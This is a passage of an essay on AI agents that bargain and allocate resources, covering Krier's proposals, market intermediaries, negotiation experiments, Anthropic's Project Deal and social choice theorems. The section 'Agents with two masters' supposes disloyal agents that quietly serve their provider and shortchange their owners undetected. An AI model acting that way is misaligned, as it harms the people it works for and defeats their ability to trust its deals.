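Even if agents could exchange messages instantly and for free, their owners would still have a reason to mislead each other. Krier hopes that cryptography will let agents combine people's preferences without exposing private data, but a proof that an owner entered 75 does not show that the owner would have refused 60. Agents that could not lie would help if every owner had to use one and nobody could mislead their own agent. The theorem also casts doubt on one of Krier's most appealing examples, in which the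 agents of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a single price for a factory's extra pollution, because the agents would still need a reason to be honest with the coalition.

Krier expects some owners to name absurd prices and suggests two safeguards. One is a fee proportional to the price an owner claims. At 10 per cent, reporting 75 instead of 60 would cost the third owner an extra 1.5, so padding would still pay if there were more than a one-in-ten chance that the developer would go to 225. A higher fee would discourage padding more, but it would also charge honest owners more for wanting to keep their street as it is. The other safeguard would make owners who veto a project reimburse the wider public for the benefits it loses, such as lower rents. Both might work, but only because they make owners pay to refuse. That weakens the owners' property rights, which Krier had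 promised members of the club would not surrender.

### Who starts with the right?

Krier acknowledges that agents cannot decide whether people begin with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. He calls this a "constitutional choice, not a technicality" and says that people have to make it collectively. He would start with the rights that courts have built up over centuries and use democratic politics to change them where necessary. He admits that these political systems are slow and often captured by special interests, but he hopes agents will improve them, partly by deliberating on citizens' behalf.

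Who holds the right first matters even if bargaining is free, because people can only offer money they have. Suppose the family next to the bar needs its sleep as badly as before but can spare only £5 a night. If the bar has the right to play, £5 will not make up for the £20 of extra earnings it would lose, so the music continues. If the family has the right to quiet, it can keep it. The law now determines whether the night is quiet, whereas in the simple version of Coase's argument it was quiet under either law. A poor family that holds the right might also sell it for £15 because the rent is due. Krier gives a similar example of a farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because he needs cash now. He adds that people tend to demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which makes the first allocation even harder to change.

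Agents that bargain with their owners' money allocate resources by demand, so a family with great need but no money has little influence. The first of Krier's two main replies is to subsidise agents, as governments fund public defenders or, in Sweden, school vouchers. Everyone could get a basic agent, with generous credits for healthcare, education and democratic decisions but none for disputes over garage parking. This would help people who would otherwise bargain badly or not at all, but their agents would still have only their owners' money to bargain with. Krier also suggests a basic allowance of "agent wealth" that people could use as they liked. This addresses the problem more directly, though its effect would depend on the size of the allowance.

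Krier's second reply is to take some matters out of the market and give everyone an equal vote. If the three homeowners voted on a payment of 50 each, the first two would approve it and the building would go ahead. The third would end up 10 worse off, which the voluntary club was supposed to prevent. That may be acceptable, and towns often make decisions this way. But somebody has to decide which issues people settle with money and which they settle by voting, and the outcome can depend heavily on that choice. Krier says neighbourhood character needs equal votes, but in his example of the ugly building he leaves it to the highest bidder. He says that agents could switch between the two modes as the issue requires, but not who would tell them which mode to use.

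### Pooling consumers

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries*, a proposal from June 2025, raises the concern that an AI agent bargaining for one person has little power. Google has no reason to manage a billion different contracts worth $20 each, so a personal agent would face the same take-it-or-leave-it terms its owner faces today. The institute, a non-profit research group, wants intermediaries that pool many consumers, find out what they hope to get from a product, and pay the supplier according to whether those consumers get it.

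Joe Edelman, one of its founders, gives an example in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*. An intermediary could group together 10,000 people who use the chatbot Claude to learn something, and offer its maker, Anthropic, more than the usual price if they learn a lot and less if they don't. As a made-up illustration, 10,000 subscriptions at $20 a month would bring in $200,000, while the contract might pay $300,000 in a month when people learned a lot and $120,000 in a month when they didn't. The more a supplier trusted its product, the wider the range it would accept.

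Contracts of this kind already exist where people can measure results cheaply. Airlines pay for engine maintenance by the hour of flying, and some health insurers pay hospitals based on how healthy their patients are. The institute thinks AI could extend these contracts to vaguer benefits by interviewing people at length about how things are going. In its example of car repair, one customer may want a car that lasts while another may care more about how it looks, so the software has to learn what each customer wants. It would then group similar customers, invite bids from garages and check the results months later. One risk is that a garage might try to bribe its customers to report good results.

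In principle, consumers would have a larger part in design than in an ordinary market, because they would help define what suppliers are rewarded for. However, a pool needs a single contract. If 6,000 of the learners want to pass an exam and 4,000 want to enjoy the subject, the intermediary would decide, under the institute's proposal, how much to reward the supplier for each result. Members who disliked that decision could move to a competing intermediary. The institute also wants intermediaries to be audited non-profits, and Edelman worries that an organisation contracting for tens of thousands of people could become too powerful.

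The Meaning Alignment Institute's funding application, *AI-driven market alternatives for a post-AGI world*, proposed starting with groups of 12 to 20 people, then running a larger trial in which an AI would spend $20,000 on whatever 200 participants would find most meaningful. The researchers would then compare the results with the participants' ordinary spending. The project got its funding, and the June 2025 proposal scheduled the trial for that summer. By August the project had become an app that suggests activities for friends, and the institute was still recruiting its first users in *Looking for testers for a Social App*. The contracts, which are the new part of the idea, were to come later. An update on the funding page promised early results "soon", but the institute's website listed none as of April 2026 and none seem to have appeared elsewhere, so the pilot does not yet provide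 evidence for or against market intermediaries.

### Agent markets with equal budgets

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a huge economy of trading agents to emerge whether or not anyone plans it. If it is closely tied to the human economy, a failure could spread in seconds, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms seem to have caused a sudden market collapse. They would rather design agent markets deliberately and keep them partly separate from ordinary money.

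To divide resources fairly, they borrow an auction from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user would get the same amount of a special currency, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power. The auction is fair if it passes the envy test, meaning that nobody would prefer anyone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own. The currency could also settle everyday conflicts. If two users want the same holiday flat for the same week, one user's agent can give way in return for a payment, and later spend it on something that user cares about more.

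Equal budgets would remove most of the influence of wealth, much as Feeding America's shares did, but unlike those shares, they would take no account of need. A wheelchair user who can stay in only two of a town's twenty hotels would have the same budget as a guest who can stay in any of them. Whether to give the wheelchair user more is a design decision that bidding cannot settle. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents would still bid more cleverly, and that people without an agent would need another way to be heard.

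They also doubt that people could supervise such a market in real time. Software would monitor the market for fraud and other anomalies, a second automated layer could freeze accounts, and human experts would see only the most complex, novel or serious cases. Human oversight would therefore depend heavily on the rule the software used to select those cases.

| Decision | Krier's bargaining agents | Market intermediaries | Planned agent markets |
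| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people start with | Courts and legislatures set their rights; they bring their own money | Consumers bring their own money | Designers give everyone equal credits |
| What counts as a good result | Each owner's price, or a majority on some issues | Consumers describe it; the intermediary measures and weighs it | Each user's instructions, plus public goals that society has agreed on |
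| How bids become a deal | Voluntary clubs, under fees that someone has yet to set | The intermediary's matching software | An auction that the designers choose |
| How people could change the rules | Through ordinary politics | By moving to another intermediary | Tomašev and colleagues want all stakeholders to support any major change, but give no procedure |

### People and agents at the bargaining table

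Qian and colleagues compared human and AI bargainers in a game where three players take turns proposing swaps of coloured chips, which are worth different amounts to each player. In the version with three colours, human groups achieved 59 per cent of the greatest possible gain and groups of AI agents 62 per cent. The models dated from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now. The 216 human players mostly proposed swapping one chip for one chip, while the AI agents tended to give away more chips than they asked for. This didn't put the agents at a disadvantage because they played only against each other. A simple statistical program that drove hard bargains did best, with up to 80 per cent.

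In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a similar game with three kinds of AI help. An adviser suggested trades, a coach commented on the player's own ideas, and a delegate traded for them. Players liked the adviser best (44 per cent, against 19 per cent for the delegate), but total gains rose significantly only in games where they could use the delegate. All three ran on the same model, but with the adviser and the coach, people changed or ignored good suggestions and went back to trading as they would have without help. Delegates also raised the gains of players who were trading for themselves, by 21.6 per cent.

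This supports Krier, since nobody could approve thousands of tiny deals a day anyway. But the experimenters had assigned a value to every chip, so the AI had complete information about what each player was supposed to want. Outside a laboratory, an agent may lack that information, and an owner who overrides it may be correcting a mistake.

People who bargain through an agent may also get less because others see it as an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to split 12 points, and any two could make a deal without the third. Each player saw the other two labelled as human or AI, although everyone was human. In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18 per cent less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled as human. They were part of fewer final deals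 (83.5 per cent against 88.2 per cent), but most of the gap came from worse terms, and they got less even when all three players agreed. Telling people that the AI was acting for a human made no clear difference.

This bears on Krier's plan for subsidised agents. If people who can't afford lawyers used free AI agents to negotiate with humans, they might get less simply because an agent was negotiating for them. The penalty might fade as agents became common, since it was about half as large in groups where most players were labelled as AI. Groups in which everyone had that label earned almost as much as groups in which everyone was labelled as human.

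### Agents with two masters

The company that provides a personal agent has its own interests. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make searching and contracting cheaper, but they point out that firms will design agents and make money from them, and that agents could cause new problems such as congestion and obscure pricing. The firm behind the asthmatic child's agent might, for example, also sell software to hauliers. If the agent settles for 4p a lorry when the hauliers would have paid 6p, the family still receives money and has no reason to suspect it could have received more.

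Krier proposes nested limits. An agent must first follow the law, then the terms of the company that provides it, and within those limits it works for its owner. He relies on competition to keep companies honest. When people can switch agents very easily, he writes, "parasitic agents get quickly identified and abandoned".

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. The agents interviewed their owners for less than ten minutes and then traded without consulting them again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, though one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic ran the same market four times, and in two of the runs it secretly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as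 a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one, to the same buyer.

The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice, and they rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of the 28 people who had the strong model in one mixed run and the weak one in the other, 11 preferred what the weak one got them. A disloyal agent that cost its owner a couple of dollars per deal would probably be just as hard to spot, though this evidence comes from volunteers at an AI company trading with colleagues, and it concerns weak agents rather than disloyal ones.

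The owners' instructions mattered less than which model the agent used. People who told their agents to bargain hard did not get significantly better prices. Other research suggests that owners do affect the results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues, results still varied substantially from one owner to another after people had delegated to AI. But owners can only choose among the models that companies offer, and Project Deal's participants could not choose at all.

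Anthropic could measure the disadvantage because it ran the same market with different models and could compare the prices. An owner sees only their own agent's deals, so catching a disloyal agent would probably take a regulator or a consumer group. They would need the right to run similar tests on commercial agents and to see what each agent's maker earns from the other side.

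## What must people decide before a machine can combine their claims?

A planner, an agent market and a food charity all need an aggregation rule, and a machine can apply whichever one its designers choose. The choice matters because different rules can produce very different allocations from the same data. Suppose a council has ten hours of home care a week to divide between two people, A and B. Without care, both have a well-being of zero. Each hour raises A's well-being by 3 units and B's by 1.

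| Rule | Hours for A | Hours for B | A's well-being | B's well-being | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greatest total | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Equal well-being | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Greatest product | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 20 |

If A gets *h* hours, A's well-being is 3*h* and B's is 10 − *h*. The total is 10 + 2*h*, so it is greatest when A gets every hour. The two are equally well off when 3*h* = 10 − *h*, which gives *h* = 2.5. The product, 3*h*(10 − *h*), is greatest when *h* is 5.

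People could reasonably defend any of these rules. The first produces the most well-being but gives B no help. The second leaves neither person behind but spends most of the hours where they do the least good. The third gives both the same number of hours, but A ends up three times as well off. If better data showed that B gains 2 units an hour, the council should redo the sums. But even with correct numbers, more data about A and B would not settle which rule is right.

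There are also many rules in between. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, treat all three as members of one family, the power means. If *a* and *b* are the two people's well-being and both count equally, the score of an allocation is

M = (½*a*^*p* + ½*b*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Setting *p* to 1 gives the greatest total well-being, and letting it approach 0 gives the greatest product. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the score comes to depend only on the worst-off person, which here leads to equal well-being. At *p* = 0.5, A gets 7.5 hours and B gets 2.5, the reverse of the split that makes their well-being equal. Any split that gives A more than 2.5 hours is best for some value of *p*, so whoever sets *p* has a great deal of control over how many hours B gets. *Balancing Act* (2024), a paper on using language models to design the goals of allocation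 software, offers designers the same three rules, but they still have to choose one.

### Voting on the rule

The council might ask a committee of three to choose the rule by majority vote. Suppose the members rank the options like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nour | Greatest total | Greatest product | Equal well-being |
| Owen | Greatest product | Equal well-being | Greatest total |
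| Pat | Equal well-being | Greatest total | Greatest product |

Nour and Pat prefer the greatest total to the greatest product. Nour and Owen prefer the greatest product to equal well-being, and Owen and Pat prefer equal well-being to the greatest total. Whichever of these the committee adopts, two of its three members would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

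In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a method that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

| Condition | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Unrestricted domain | The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle |
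| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher |
| Non-dictatorship | There is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two |

By Arrow's theorem, no method meets all five conditions when a finite group has more than two options. Majority voting on pairs of options meets all of them except social ordering.

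In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related theorem about honesty in methods that pick a winner instead of producing a ranking. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states it, no such method can have all of the following properties: it accepts any combination of rankings, always picks exactly one winner, has at least three options that can win, has no dictator, and never lets anyone get a result they like better by submitting a false ranking.

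The Borda count is subject to both theorems. Voters rank the options, and an option earns points for its place on each ballot. Suppose a second committee, made up of Ines, Joe and Kim, is choosing how many hours A should get. There are four options, so a first place earns 4 points and a last place earns 1. Ines likes 5 hours best, then 7.5, 2.5 and 10. Joe and Kim both rank 7.5 first, then 5, 2.5 and 10. If everyone votes honestly, 7.5 hours beats 5 hours by 11 points to 10. But if Ines moves 7.5 hours to the bottom of her ballot, its score falls to 9 and her favourite wins. The Borda count therefore also violates Arrow's independence condition, because the collective ranking of 5 hours against 7.5 has reversed even though nobody has changed their own ranking of the two.

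Many AI developers already use the Borda count, perhaps without realising it. To train a language model on human feedback, they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit a single scoring model to all the replies. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that this scoring model ranks the answers as a Borda count would, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) repeats the result. The voting rule therefore comes from the standard training method, not from the people who compare the answers.

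### What the theorems rule out

Both theorems apply to AI systems as well as committees, because they cover every possible way of getting from rankings to a result, regardless of who or what does the work or how fast. Therefore, no software can combine every possible set of rankings in a way that meets all of Arrow's conditions.

More computing power may make dishonesty easier. In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed that under some voting methods, working out how to gain by lying is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a way to solve every large case in a reasonable time. A voter who wants to lie also needs to know a lot about how others will vote. A personal agent that could predict other people's ballots and test thousands of false ones would probably weaken both obstacles.

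The theorems imply only that no method can exclude cycles, or chances to gain by lying, in every case. Neither has to arise in any particular vote, and majority voting avoids both when there are just two options. The theorems do not show that AI systems cannot help people make good collective decisions, or that democracy is incoherent, as the political scientist William Riker and his followers have argued. Arrow himself called his conditions value judgments. Sometimes it makes sense to give one of them up, and choosing which one is a design decision.

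One solution is to restrict the preferences that the method has to handle. Suppose the options lie along a line, and each person has an ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Then, with an odd number of voters, majority cycles cannot occur, the median voter's ideal point wins, and nobody can gain by lying. On the first committee, Pat's preferences cause the cycle. If the three rules are ordered by how many hours they give A (2.5, 5 and 10), Pat likes both ends better than the middle. Some evidence from deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue before voting on it, suggests that discussion moves preferences towards the pattern that prevents cycles. But software that assumed this pattern and rejected Pat's ballot as invalid would remove the cycle by excluding Pat from the vote.

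Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to collect more than rankings. If people grade each option from excellent to terrible, a method that ranks options by their middle grade can meet versions of all five of Arrow's conditions. However, "good" has to mean roughly the same thing to everyone, or the grades carry no more information than rankings do. Amartya Sen proved that measuring how strongly each person feels is not enough either, unless those strengths can be compared between people. Collecting more information helps less with honest reporting than with fairness, because Gibbard's own version of the theorem also covers grades and other kinds of ballot. It shows that under any method with more than two possible results and no dictator, the best thing to report sometimes depends on what others report.

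*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) concludes from a theorem of this kind that the AI agent's own judgement could only break ties, because under conditions close to Arrow's, the best outcome always maximises some function of everyone's well-being. That would be a strong safeguard if people had already agreed on the function, but the theorem only guarantees that one exists. The council's three rules correspond to three different functions. If the agent had only rankings to work with, Arrow's theorem implies that the function would be the well-being of a dictator.

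### Whose well-being, and in what units?

Arrow's problem arises only after somebody has decided which people and options to include. If the council adds a third person, C, who gains 4 units an hour, it must move all ten hours from A to C to get the greatest total, although nothing about A has changed. The council also has to decide whether B's daughter, who cares for B when nobody else comes, counts as a person with well-being of her own or merely as a reason why B needs fewer hours.

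The 3 and the 1 also depend on a comparison between people. Suppose they come from questionnaires, and B is stoical and rarely gives high numbers. If one of B's units is really worth four of A's, maximizing the total gives every hour to B. Maximizing the product still gives each person five hours, because changing B's units multiplies every product by the same amount. But this rule depends on where zero is set. If A would have 6 units of well-being with no care at all, maximizing the product gives A 4 hours and B 6. Equalizing well-being requires a different comparison, of how well off the two people are overall.

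Better questionnaires would help, but the right exchange rate depends partly on what well-being is. If it is a feeling, nobody can observe it in two people at once. If it means getting what one wants, the council could score each person's worst outcome as 0 and their best as 100. Someone happy with cheap food would then count as no better off than someone who insists on caviar and gets it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this may be unfair to the person with modest tastes. People also get used to hardship, so B may ask for very little after years without help. It is easier to compare what people can do, such as washing, dressing and leaving the house, but somebody has to choose which abilities to count.

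Rankings alone do not distinguish need from demand. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and a planner considers taking some of Peter's money for Paul. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it. In a second case, Peter is poor, and Paul is rich and wants another Bugatti. Paul still favours the transfer from Peter and Peter still opposes it. A rule that responds only to the pattern of preferences has to treat the two transfers alike, so a system that puts need first must take in facts about people's circumstances.

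It also needs a threshold. If the council decides that a decent life takes 6 units of well-being, A needs two hours and B needs six. The council can meet both needs and let people bid for the two hours left over. At a threshold of 8 units, A needs 2.67 hours and B needs eight, so ten hours is not enough for both and the council needs another rule to choose between them. If demand came first and A's family could outbid B's for all ten hours, B would get nothing under either threshold.

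### Learning the rule from people's judgements

People may not need to write the rule down, because AI could learn it from the decisions they make. Pardeshi and colleagues assume that a policy maker has some value of *p* in mind, perhaps without knowing it, and show how software could infer it from past choices. For example, an official who gives A 7.5 hours seems to be using *p* = 0.5. But an official who maximises the product, and counts A three times as heavily as B, would make the same choice. Software could distinguish the two by looking at more cases. If A's gain fell to 1 unit an hour, the first official would split the hours evenly, while the second would still give A 7.5.

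Pardeshi and colleagues prove that software can learn such rules from a manageable number of examples, even when some of the judgements are noisy. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of people if each person's weight is set in advance, but slightly faster than the number of people if the software has to learn the weights too.

The researchers tested the method with data from the food charity whose stakeholders had helped to write its matching rule. The data provided realistic estimates of how much 18 stakeholders valued each possible recipient, but the researchers chose *p* and the weights themselves. They generated judgements from these values and checked whether the software could recover them. With enough data and little noise, it came close. This is good evidence that the method works when people's judgements follow a power mean, but it does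 not show that anyone at the charity judges that way. If an official always helped whoever had waited longest, they would not be using a power mean, but the software would still report the *p* that fitted best.

Software that perfectly copies a decision maker's rule also copies its faults, so if officials have neglected people like B for years, the software will neglect them too. If one official's record implies *p* = 0.5 and another's implies *p* = 0, somebody has to decide whose judgement to follow or how to average the two values.

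If there is a correct rule, collecting more people's judgements could make a majority more likely to find it or more likely to miss it. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that when people judge independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows if each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and almost certain to be wrong if each is more likely to be wrong. It is hard to see how anyone could check which of these holds for fairness without already knowing the correct rule.

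Collecting more judgements helps to find out what a whole population thinks. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, models a system that puts randomly chosen issues to randomly chosen people and then makes decisions for everyone. On yes-or-no issues, following the majority of a large enough sample comes close to the greatest possible agreement with the population. By Qiu's formula, halving the error takes about four times as many answers. But when an issue has three or more possible outcomes, versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to samples still conflict, however large the sample is.

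The designers of such a system also decide how important each issue is, which outcomes the system may produce and, if there are more than two, how to score partial agreement. They also choose whether to give each person's vote equal weight. If they do, a majority would reject a change that gave B 20 units but took 1 unit from each of ten residents. Weighting votes by how much each person stands to gain or lose would reverse the result, but it brings back the problem of comparing gains and losses between people.

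### Giving every group its share

Majority rule is especially hard on minorities when a system uses the same rule thousands of times. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (*The End Justifies the Mean*, 2026) study scoring rules like the food charity's, which weight each feature of an applicant and rank applicants by score. Each voter proposes a set of weights, and the system must merge these into one set. Baharav and colleagues want a group that makes up 40 per cent of voters to agree with at least 40 per cent of the resulting comparisons between applicants, averaged over time.

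Suppose 60 per cent of residents want the most disabled applicants to get home care first, and 40 per cent want the least disabled first because they expect them to recover soonest. The obvious method is to average the weights that residents give to disability. The opposing weights partly cancel out, but the average still favours more disabled applicants, so the majority's preference decides every comparison.

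Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean instead. Each set of weights is like an arrow, and the angle between two arrows shows how often the two sets give different results, from never at 0° to always at 180°. The angular mean is the arrow with the smallest average squared angle to everyone's. Here it lies 72° from the majority's arrow and 108° from the minority's, so the majority agrees with 60 per cent of its comparisons and the minority with 40 per cent. They prove that the angular mean gives every group at least its proportional share, provided that applicants' features vary evenly in all directions.

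The result is impressive, but it can produce an odd rule. Suppose the only other feature on file is time on the waiting list, which neither group cares about. The angular mean gives waiting time a weight of 0.95 and disability a weight of 0.31, so it gives each group its share by ranking people mostly on waiting time. The formula does not determine whether a long wait should help or hurt an applicant, because both versions give the groups the same shares. Somebody has to choose between them, and most applicants would care a lot about that choice.

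The choice of method may matter less in practice. When Baharav and colleagues compared five methods on real data about self-driving car dilemmas, kidney allocation and food donation, people's views were similar enough that every method gave everyone far more than their proportional share. The methods' results diverged only when the researchers kept just the two features that people disagreed about most. On the kidney data, averaging the weights then gave the worst-served participant 0.3 times their proportional share, compared with 3.3 times under the angular mean. A more flexible method that adjusts to each batch of cases did far better than either, but nobody can publish it as one fixed list of weights.

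Proportionality is also a value choice. It treats all comparisons between applicants as equally important, and it lets a group lose now if it wins later, which doesn't help someone who needs care this month. No fixed scoring rule can guarantee full proportionality within every batch, though the gap shrinks quickly as batches get larger. If some residents want applicants of a certain religion to come last, the ranking will agree with them in proportion to their numbers too, unless someone has excluded that claim beforehand.

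### Who chooses the rule for choosing rules?

The council could ask 100 residents to vote on which rule to use. Suppose 34 of them rank the greatest total first, then the greatest product, then equal well-being. Another 33 prefer the greatest product, then equal well-being, then the greatest total. The last 33 prefer equal well-being, then the greatest product, then the greatest total. If residents vote only for their first choice, the greatest total wins with 34 votes and B gets no care. If they compare the rules in pairs, the greatest product beats the greatest total by 66 to 34 and equal well-being by 67 to 33, so B gets five hours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses almost the same numbers to show how much the results of different voting methods can differ. The council therefore has to choose a voting method first, and it needs a way to make that choice too.

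A constitution stops this regress in practice by setting out who may change the rules and how. Most institutions work this way, and it would be unreasonable to delay a care service until something better exists. But a constitution's rules cannot justify the initial choice of who wrote it and who could approve it. Baum gives the example of men voting on whether women could vote.

Requiring near-unanimity seems fairer because few people could then complain that others had imposed the rule on them, but it also lets a small minority keep whichever rule applies until people agree. If any change takes 90 votes out of 100, any 11 residents can block it. If the current rule is the greatest total, the 34 residents who like it best can block the greatest product indefinitely, although the other 66 prefer it. Unanimity can also rest on a mistake. Two men may both want to fight a duel because each overestimates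 his chances of winning. Similarly, A and B might both vote for the greatest total because each expects to gain more than the other from an hour of care.

Repeated revision is more promising, because the first rule does not have to be right if people can see its effects and change it. It works best with a constitution that sets when reviews happen and who can call one. Without such limits, a committee like Nour, Owen and Pat's could replace its rule at every meeting and never settle on one, and whoever decided when to stop meeting would in effect choose the rule. People must also be able to take part in the revision. If the council starts with the greatest-total rule and reviews it after a year, B will have gone that year without help and may not be well enough to come to the meeting. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum of care would make the review fairer, but the council would have to adopt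 the guarantee before the first review.

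## Why should people take part if a machine would allocate better?

People who are ill, poor or short of time often miss the meetings where others set the rules, and a machine might serve them better. Suppose 1,000 people in a town need home care, and 900 of them get enough under rules that a residents' assembly wrote. The council tests software that chooses its own rules and finds that 950 would get enough. If the town keeps the assembly's rules so that residents can have a say, fifty more people will go without a wash or a hot meal.

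### The case from results

Participation takes time, and some people have more of it than others. In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Olken (2010) studied Indonesian villages choosing projects such as roads and water systems. Attending a village meeting took about three hours, and most attendees were officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups. A typical meeting had 9 to 15 hamlet representatives plus various village leaders, although the median village in the East Java part of the study had about 1,500 households.

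Negotiation can also be slow. American doctors, patients and donor families took ten years to agree on an algorithm for allocating donated kidneys, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. If the new rule was better than the old one, the delay harmed some patients.

Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* calls instrumentalists, judge political institutions only by their results. Richard Arneson argues that one person may hold power over another only if this protects the other's interests or rights. On this view, residents have a claim to share power over someone else's care only if sharing it improves that person's care. Steven Wall reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the other values people cite for democracy fail to justify it. FEE's *What Is Democracy Worth?* (2016) asks whether people should value democracy as they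 value a hammer, which they would replace if another tool worked better. Critics such as Jason Brennan add that voters know little about politics and tend to reason towards conclusions that suit their side.

Software might be fairer as well as more accurate. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher is mostly worried about rule by algorithm, but he takes seriously the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation gives officials less room to act on biases they are unaware of. Zarsky even suspects that some unease about automation comes from privileged people who benefit from officials' discretion. Danaher does not endorse the argument, because programmers can build the same biases into code, but he thinks careful programmers might reduce them.

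Arguing from results requires an agreed way to measure them. If the assembly's 900 people included everyone who cannot get out of bed, and the software's 950 did not, many residents would prefer the assembly's rules. An instrumentalist could answer that the software might do better on every measure that anyone takes seriously. That is possible, and defenders of participation would then have to justify a worse result for somebody.

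### What a designer does not know

John Dewey thought that even experts who know how to solve a problem need the public to tell them where the problem is. In the villages Olken studied, nearly everyone he interviewed would rather have a second-best project in their own hamlet than their favourite in another hamlet, where they could not use it. A planner who asked each household to choose between a road and a well would have received honest answers without learning that location mattered more. This differs from Hayek's knowledge problem, which concerns facts scattered among many people, because the planner would not know which facts to ask for.

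Software is getting better at finding out what people need. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built an AI interviewer. In two days, it held 45-minute spoken conversations with more than 90 people about their lives and their views on issues such as the minimum wage. A language model then predicted each person's position on three proposals from the transcripts, with an average accuracy of 82 per cent. People would probably have told an interviewer like this about the hamlets, but somebody would still have had to notice that location mattered and include it in the rule.

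The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that large groups also solve problems better than experts do. She relies on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a randomly chosen group of problem-solvers with limited ability typically outperforms a group of the best ones. Critics dispute both the theorem and its use in politics. Even if the theorem holds, it is an argument for variety, some of which the council could get by running several different models.

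### Protection against neglect

John Stuart Mill argued that rulers find it harder to ignore people who have a share of power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence for this. After African Americans regained the vote in 1965, they secured many more benefits from the state. Amartya Sen observed that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine. Politicians who want to win elections have a reason to notice that people are hungry.

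This evidence is about human rulers, who may gain from neglecting people. Software has no personal interests, but the people who pay for it and configure it do, and public bodies have already run automated systems that harmed the people who depended on them. As Danaher points out, if a small group of programmers and managers controls the algorithm, rule by algorithm becomes rule by experts, which raises the same questions about legitimacy.

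Voting does not always protect people either, especially if they have little say in what goes on the ballot. Olken randomly assigned his 49 villages to choose projects at meetings or by direct vote. Each village put forward two projects, one from the whole village and one from its women. Under direct voting, the women's project was more likely to go to a poor hamlet, but it was also more likely to be a type that village leaders preferred, such as a road. Olken thinks this happened because the experiment changed only the final choice, and leaders had more influence over the shortlist in poor hamlets.

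### A claim to govern themselves

Carol Gould argues that people should be masters of their own lives, and that this requires an equal voice in laws and institutions because they shape everyone's life so deeply. People are entitled to make some bad choices for themselves, and on this view a group may do the same in matters its members share. The town could then keep its assembly even though the software would allocate better.

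However, the fifty people who miss out on care may not have chosen the assembly's rules. Anyone who votes against a rule and loses has to live under other people's choice, so if self-government means following only one's own will, everyone has to agree. Estlund, a philosopher who defends democracy, writes that a right to self-government in this sense "would also be a right against democracy".

A better argument for taking part is based on equality. Thomas Christiano argues that because people disagree about how to run things and have biased views of their own and others' interests, they can see that they count as equals only if each has an equal say. Niko Kolodny argues that people who have more power to use force on others also have higher social status.

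Whoever chooses the software's objective has a power that the other residents lack. Software that rules all residents alike would therefore solve Kolodny's problem of some people outranking others only if nobody had chosen its objective.

The town might also vote to hand over its decisions to the machine. Some philosophers think that a community's right to govern itself includes the right to choose undemocratic institutions. On Christiano's view, however, a majority may not abolish the democratic rights of some members. The handover would be much less objectionable if everyone gave up the same powers and the next vote could restore them.

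### Decisions that people can check

Danaher's argument is about legitimacy, which gives a public body the right to coerce people. He argues that a legitimate process must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. Algorithms can therefore threaten legitimacy even when they produce good results.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space. Workers know that the aim is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the software. Danaher thinks people need to know more than the aim when the decisions are public. They do not need to follow every line of code, but they must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision. In the previous section's example, B should be able to learn that the greatest-total rule gives B no care because each hour helps B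 less than it helps A, and to argue that this is a bad reason. Trade secrets, machine learning and the habit of building new software on layers of old code make that difficult.

Simple rules avoid many of these difficulties. A food bank can check the Food Drop rule without having helped to write it. People can therefore understand a rule without taking part in making it, although Danaher's first premise requires both understanding and participation.

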